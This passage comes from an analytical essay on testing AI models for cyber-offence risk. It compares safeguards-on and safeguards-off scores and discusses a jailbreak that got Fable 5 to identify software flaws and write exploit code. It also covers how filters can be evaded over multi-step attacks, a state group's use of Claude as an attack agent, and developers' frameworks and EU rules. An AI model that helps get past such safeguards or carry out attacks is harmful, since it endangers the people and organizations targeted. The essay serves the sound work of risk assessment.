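The opposing argument is that a release does harm only if it lets people do something they couldn't do before. For anyone who could already use Opus 4.8, what matters is how much Fable 5 adds, and Anthropic concluded that it adds nothing on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that layers of safeguards make Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models".

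Anthropic therefore relies on the two versions for different judgments. It used Mythos 5's scores to decide that the model needed strong safeguards, and Fable 5's expected performance to argue that the release was acceptable.

One objection is that a production score depends on filters that can change without a new model. Anthropic calls Fable 5's results on its tests of harmful requests a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates filters and system prompts on a different schedule from its models. By 1 July, about three weeks after launch, Fable 5 had a new filter but the same weights.

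A supporter of production scores can answer that the developer should repeat the tests after every change. The developer could even run a new filter on stored transcripts, as Anthropic did with the transcripts of its hacking incidents, but a stored transcript can't show what an attacker would have tried after being blocked.

The score also depends on how hard attackers try, and most benchmarks include each request only once, in plain terms. Testers can fix this by trying to get past the safeguards, but they then measure the safeguards as well as the model, as recommended in the combined approach.

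The comparison with existing models also has a weakness, because it assumes that the risk from Opus 4.8 is acceptable. If each new model only has to match what is already available, risk can rise a little with each release without any release failing the test.

A draft scale that Anthropic published for rating jailbreaks shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, would have rated as serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. The same output today would get the lowest rating because every scanner detects it. A low rating makes sense for one old, well-known flaw, but it is less reassuring for a general skill such as writing exploits, where one more source may add little harm because existing sources already do a great deal.

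### One jailbreak and two ways to judge it

Both kinds of reasoning appeared in a dispute that began three days after Fable 5's launch. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

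Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it produced. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight of the weaker models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic had already argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model, and that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases.

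The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, so its reasoning is uncertain. A jailbreak with a harmless result can still be a reason to worry. If the filter misses one request it should have blocked, it may also miss a dangerous one, and the model behind the filter can do much more than Haiku 4.5.

The strength of that evidence depends on which request got through. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably benign, a band it calls the "safety margin", so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It says the Amazon technique got a borderline request through, one that involved only routine defensive work. That is weaker evidence of a serious failure than if a clearly harmful request had got through. However, both this description and the tests of weaker models come from Anthropic, the company whose product was suspended.

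Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter to block the technique, although it causes more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Such a change could lower Fable 5's production score on harmless work even if the danger from the model had hardly changed.

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that, before lifting the controls, the government approved it for US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government evidently gave more weight to knowing who the users were than to having the stronger filter.

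### Measuring skill and safeguards separately

The combined approach is to report what the model can do without restrictions and then test how well the safeguards hold. Its main advantage is that a change in one measurement doesn't invalidate the other. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5's filter, Mythos 5's scores remained valid and only the safeguards needed new tests.

Anthropic's September card reports Mythos 5.1's hacking skill in one part, the share of harmful examples that Fable 5.1's filter flags in another, and attempts to defeat the filter in a third. Good results in the second part don't guarantee good results in the third, since a filter might catch every plainly worded request and still fail against someone who rewords it.

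A simple model shows how skill and safeguards combine. Suppose that attackers make *N* serious attempts a year with a public model, and that a share *f* of these get past the safeguards. An attempt that gets past succeeds with probability *s*. With the tools that attackers already have, including any fallback model, it would have succeeded with probability *b*. If a blocked attacker does no better or worse than with those existing tools, then

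extra successful attacks = *N* × *f* × (*s* − *b*)

This example uses invented numbers. It assumes 1,000 attempts a year and a 10% chance of success with existing tools. Tests with safeguards off place *s* between 70% and 90%, but tests of the safeguards narrow *f* only to between 0.1% and 10%. The table shows the extra successful attacks per year.

| Attempts that get past the safeguards | Skill of 70% | Skill of 80% | Skill of 90% |
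|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 10% | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Uncertainty about skill changes the estimate by about a third, while uncertainty about the safeguards changes it by a factor of 100. Because these quantities multiply, the one with the widest relative range causes most of the uncertainty. A better test of the safeguards could therefore narrow the estimate a great deal, while a better hacking benchmark would hardly help.

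If a model's weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, so *f* is close to 1 and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about skill. Skill can also be the main uncertainty when a model is barely better than existing tools. If *s* − *b* could be anything from 1% to 30%, that range alone can change the estimate by a factor of 30.

The share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards is hard to estimate. Anthropic reports that expert testers got past Fable's safeguards on some narrow tasks but found no method that worked across most tasks. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate for attempts like theirs is probably below 0.3%. But real attackers may have more time or better methods, and they can share what works.

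The share also varies with the attack's length. If an attacker has an 80% chance of getting each step past the filter, and the steps are independent, a ten-step attack gets through about 11% of the time. A technique that works on every kind of step would remove this protection.

For this reason an average can hide the main danger. Suppose that only 0.1% of attempts normally get past the safeguards, which means 0.7 extra attacks a year at a skill of 80%. Suppose also that each year there is a 10% chance that someone publishes a general jailbreak, which takes the developer ten days to fix. Those ten days would see about 27 attempts and about 19 extra successful attacks. Averaged over many years, the rare event adds 1.9 attacks a year, more than twice the 0.7 from attempts that normally get past.

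In this example, fixing the jailbreak in five days instead of ten would prevent more attacks than eliminating the steady leak. Anthropic has a similar aim for Fable 5. It thinks completely preventing general jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it tries to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. It also keeps 30 days of customer data to help with this.

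A developer can use the same equation to set a target for its safeguards. If the developer will accept at most seven extra attacks a year and the model's skill is 80%, no more than 1% of attempts may get past them. For a model with a skill of 45%, the limit would be 2%. The target depends on the score without safeguards, so a developer who plans to release only the guarded version still needs that score.

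This risk model is too simple to forecast actual attacks. A more skilled AI may attract more attackers, so *N* and *s* are not independent. Safeguard tests also rarely measure *f* directly. They usually record how long experts needed to get past the safeguards, or how many simple tasks an automated attacker completed. Converting these results into a share of real attempts requires guessing how persistent attackers are.

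Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks uses several of the same factors. It rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort an attack then requires and how easily others can find the technique. Anthropic adds up the four ratings and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets 0 regardless of the other ratings, just as the equation gives zero when *s* equals *b*. The scale covers only jailbreaks that someone has already found, so a developer can't use it to work out how many remain undiscovered.

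### Why compliance and accuracy do not measure risk

The equation treats all successful attacks as equally harmful and takes the number of attempts as given. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in February 2025 that cyber tests leave out how much harm attacks would do and how often people would attempt them. Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and how bad the consequences would be. In their view, a benchmark identifies a hazard but supplies only part of the evidence about its likely frequency.

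For their own experiment, they wrote 100 questions an attacker might ask an assistant during an operation, such as a request to fix a bug in a script. Each question had a neutrally worded version and a version that revealed the malicious purpose.

| Model | Complied with neutral wording | Answered correctly | Complied when the purpose was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% | 64% |
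| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% | 81% |

The models were willing to help, and their answers were correct about half the time or less. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate. The help made attackers somewhat faster but did not greatly reduce their costs or let them attack many more victims. Complete beginners still couldn't carry out an attack from start to finish, and the techniques were not new.

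The researchers give phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information, as an example of a skill that had not clearly led to more attacks. Language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Writing the emails may never have been what limited attackers. The researchers acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

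They consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which skills will become dangerous. A skill that attackers ignore today may become useful when circumstances change, so broad testing serves as an early warning. They reply that their framework is surely incomplete, but that researchers with limited time have to set priorities. The two views are compatible, because a developer can test many skills to notice changes without treating every high score as a high risk.

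The "moderate" rating applies to chat assistants from 2024. The researchers expected concern to grow if models began to automate attacks and make them cheaper to repeat. In 2025, a state-sponsored group used Claude as an agent against about 30 organizations. The rating has therefore held up less well than the researchers' argument that scores are not the same as risks.

Later work has filled some of the gap. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends testing whether a model does key parts of an attack significantly better than other available resources. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had asked for baselines of this kind. But the Forum still lists how test performance translates into risk as an open question.

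In November 2026, Saebo and colleagues argued that skill tests alone are not enough to decide whether to release a model, and that models should also have to pass tests of dual-use risk before they go public. Their threat score, the success rate on risky jobs, does not measure whether attackers would adopt the model or how much damage they would do. A test based on this score would also be easy to pass, because a model whose filter refuses every plainly worded risky request gets a threat score of zero, and the benchmark made no sustained attempt to get past the filters.

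### What company frameworks and the EU Code specify

Every company in the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes what happens when a model reaches one. The table paraphrases one cyber threshold from each of six members' frameworks, as of January 2026.

| Company | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow |
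| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help |
| Microsoft ("High") | Give people with low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI ("High") | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |

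As the Forum quotes them, none of these thresholds specifies whether the safeguards are on or off. Their purpose suggests that the safeguards should be off, because developers use the thresholds to identify when a model could do serious harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind's wording is harder to read this way, since expected harm depends partly on how many attackers get past the safeguards.

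The Frontier Model Forum also reports that developers often test at three stages: before adding any safety measures, to find the model's maximum skill; after adding them, to see how much they reduce harmful capability; and as close to release as possible, to capture late changes from training. This matches the combined approach, but the Forum presents it as common practice and not as a rule.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet its obligations in California and the EU, has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people for large operations. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 based on tests with safeguards off, but noted that it was getting closer to Tier 2. Because the model's test results were so strong, the company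 still gave the public version additional safeguards to block potentially harmful offensive uses, so the tier alone did not determine how much protection that version needed.

In an example framework from METR (2025), the developer first decides whether a risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. The framework's tiers depend on the model's capabilities, but the second assessment would make little sense unless it accounted for the new safeguards. A developer following this procedure therefore needs evidence about at least two versions of the model, one without the new safeguards and one with them.

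The EU's guidance is more specific about access. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers tests for systemic risks, including cyber offence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the Code must give independent outside evaluators adequate access, including to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. They are exempt from outside evaluation if the model is demonstrably as safe as a comparable one, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

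According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code also requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities with methods at least as good as the state of the art. These methods should minimize the risk that a test underestimates the model or that the model deceives the testers. They should also match the abilities of likely attackers and the way the company expects people to use the model. Examples include better tools, more computing time and fine-tuning.

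These provisions support testing more than one version. A test meant to match a capable attacker should remove or bypass refusals, while a test meant to match expected use should include the safeguards users will encounter. The provisions summarized here do not make either score decisive for a release.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models or order recalls began a year later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models, and thought it might influence practice elsewhere.

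In the United States, Anthropic promised after the June suspension to give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The partners could then measure skill and test the safeguards independently, although this is one company's voluntary commitment.

### Matching the version to the decision

Much of the disagreement disappears once the decision is clear. The table suggests a version for each of the main ones.

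| Decision | Version to test | What its score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How strong public safeguards should be | Helpful-only, or safeguards off if the model rarely refuses | How often attackers will get past them |
| Whether to release with those safeguards | Production, with testers trying to get past them | Later changes to the filters |
| Whom to trust with wider access | The version those customers would get | Stolen accounts and dishonest customers |
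| How to control internal use | The version that staff and internal agents run | Harmful actions that nobody asked for |
| How well to protect the weights | One retrained to comply and to hack better | The chance of theft |
| Whether to publish the weights | One retrained to comply and to hack better | Improvements that others make later |
| Which developer's model is more skilled | The same configuration of each, with as few refusals as possible | Differences in tools and instructions |

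With trusted access, the developer replaces some technical safeguards with checks on customers. The safeguards-off score then describes what an approved customer can do, so testing Fable would help little in deciding whether to give a company Mythos. The remaining risk depends on how well the developer chooses its customers and protects their accounts.

Internal use involves two risks that call for different evidence. A version without refusals gives the more cautious estimate of the risk that an employee might misuse the model. To assess the risk that the model might do harm on its own initiative, testers need the version that staff run, because retraining could change the behaviour they want to observe. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to customers. When it assesses whether Fable 5 might undermine an outside organization's work, it treats the model's behaviour as a mixture of Mythos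 5's and Opus 4.8's, since both handle Fable's traffic.

The thresholds in company frameworks may mislead decisions about protecting model weights. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these thresholds focus on help for people with little skill and generally don't address highly skilled, well-funded groups. Those groups are the most likely to be able to steal a model and retrain it. A developer deciding how much to spend on security should therefore ask what experts could do with the weights, even if the model helps them less than it helps beginners.

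A decision to publish the weights requires the same test as an assessment of theft risk, but the developer should treat the result differently. Theft may be unlikely, whereas publication is certain to give everyone access, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. For its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to comply and to solve hacking tasks, which is close to what this decision requires.

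Comparing different developers' scores is difficult even when the test configurations match. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers use different tools, prompts and fine-tuning to draw out a model's skill, and that no standard exists for doing so. Two models tested with safeguards off can also differ in how much refusal training they have had, which their scores don't show. Production scores allow a fair comparison only of what customers get from two services on a given date.

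Testers can't always get the version they need, particularly for closed models. They may still be able to judge the risk if they know how many tasks the model refused. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve half of the Cybench tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra can solve between 66% and 99% of them, depending on how its refused runs would have ended, so it would need the safeguards in any case. GPT-5.6 Sol's range is 9% to 100%, so the company would have to obtain a version that refuses less, or add the safeguards without knowing whether Sol needs them.
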